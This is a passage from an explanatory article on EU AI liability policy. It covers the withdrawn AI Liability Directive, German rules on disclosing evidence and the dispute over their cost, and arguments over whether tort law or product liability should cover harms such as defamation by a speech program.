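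The principle is less foreign to German law than the complaint suggests. The German government points to comparable disclosure rules in competition, copyright and patent law, and its bill lets judges restrict access to confidential material. Wagner shares the concern about secrets and calls for an in camera procedure, in which a court can examine sensitive evidence behind closed doors. The complaint about record-keeping would have been weaker against the AILD, which covered only systems for which the AI Act already requires records.

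Nobody knows how often claimants will use disclosure. The German federal government assumed that claimants would apply for it in 10 percent of product liability cases, and that each application would take an average of 30 minutes of court time. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, replied that both figures were far too low, partly because a claimant has nothing to lose by asking.

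The disagreement continued after the withdrawal. Axel Voss's office defended the directive, even though it offered less than the strict operator liability in Voss's 2020 report. In his 2026 opinion for the Bundestag, Wagner wrote that the EU had been right to abandon the proposal. He accepted that the PLD will not cover some of the damage AI software causes, but argued that tort law is the right place to protect personality rights because it lets judges weigh them against freedom of information.

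That is a good argument against extending product liability to insults and invasions of privacy, but a weak one against the AILD, which would have left the weighing to tort law and changed only how a claimant gets and proves the facts. Someone defamed by a speech program's output still has to rely on section 823, with whatever evidence she can obtain under section 142.
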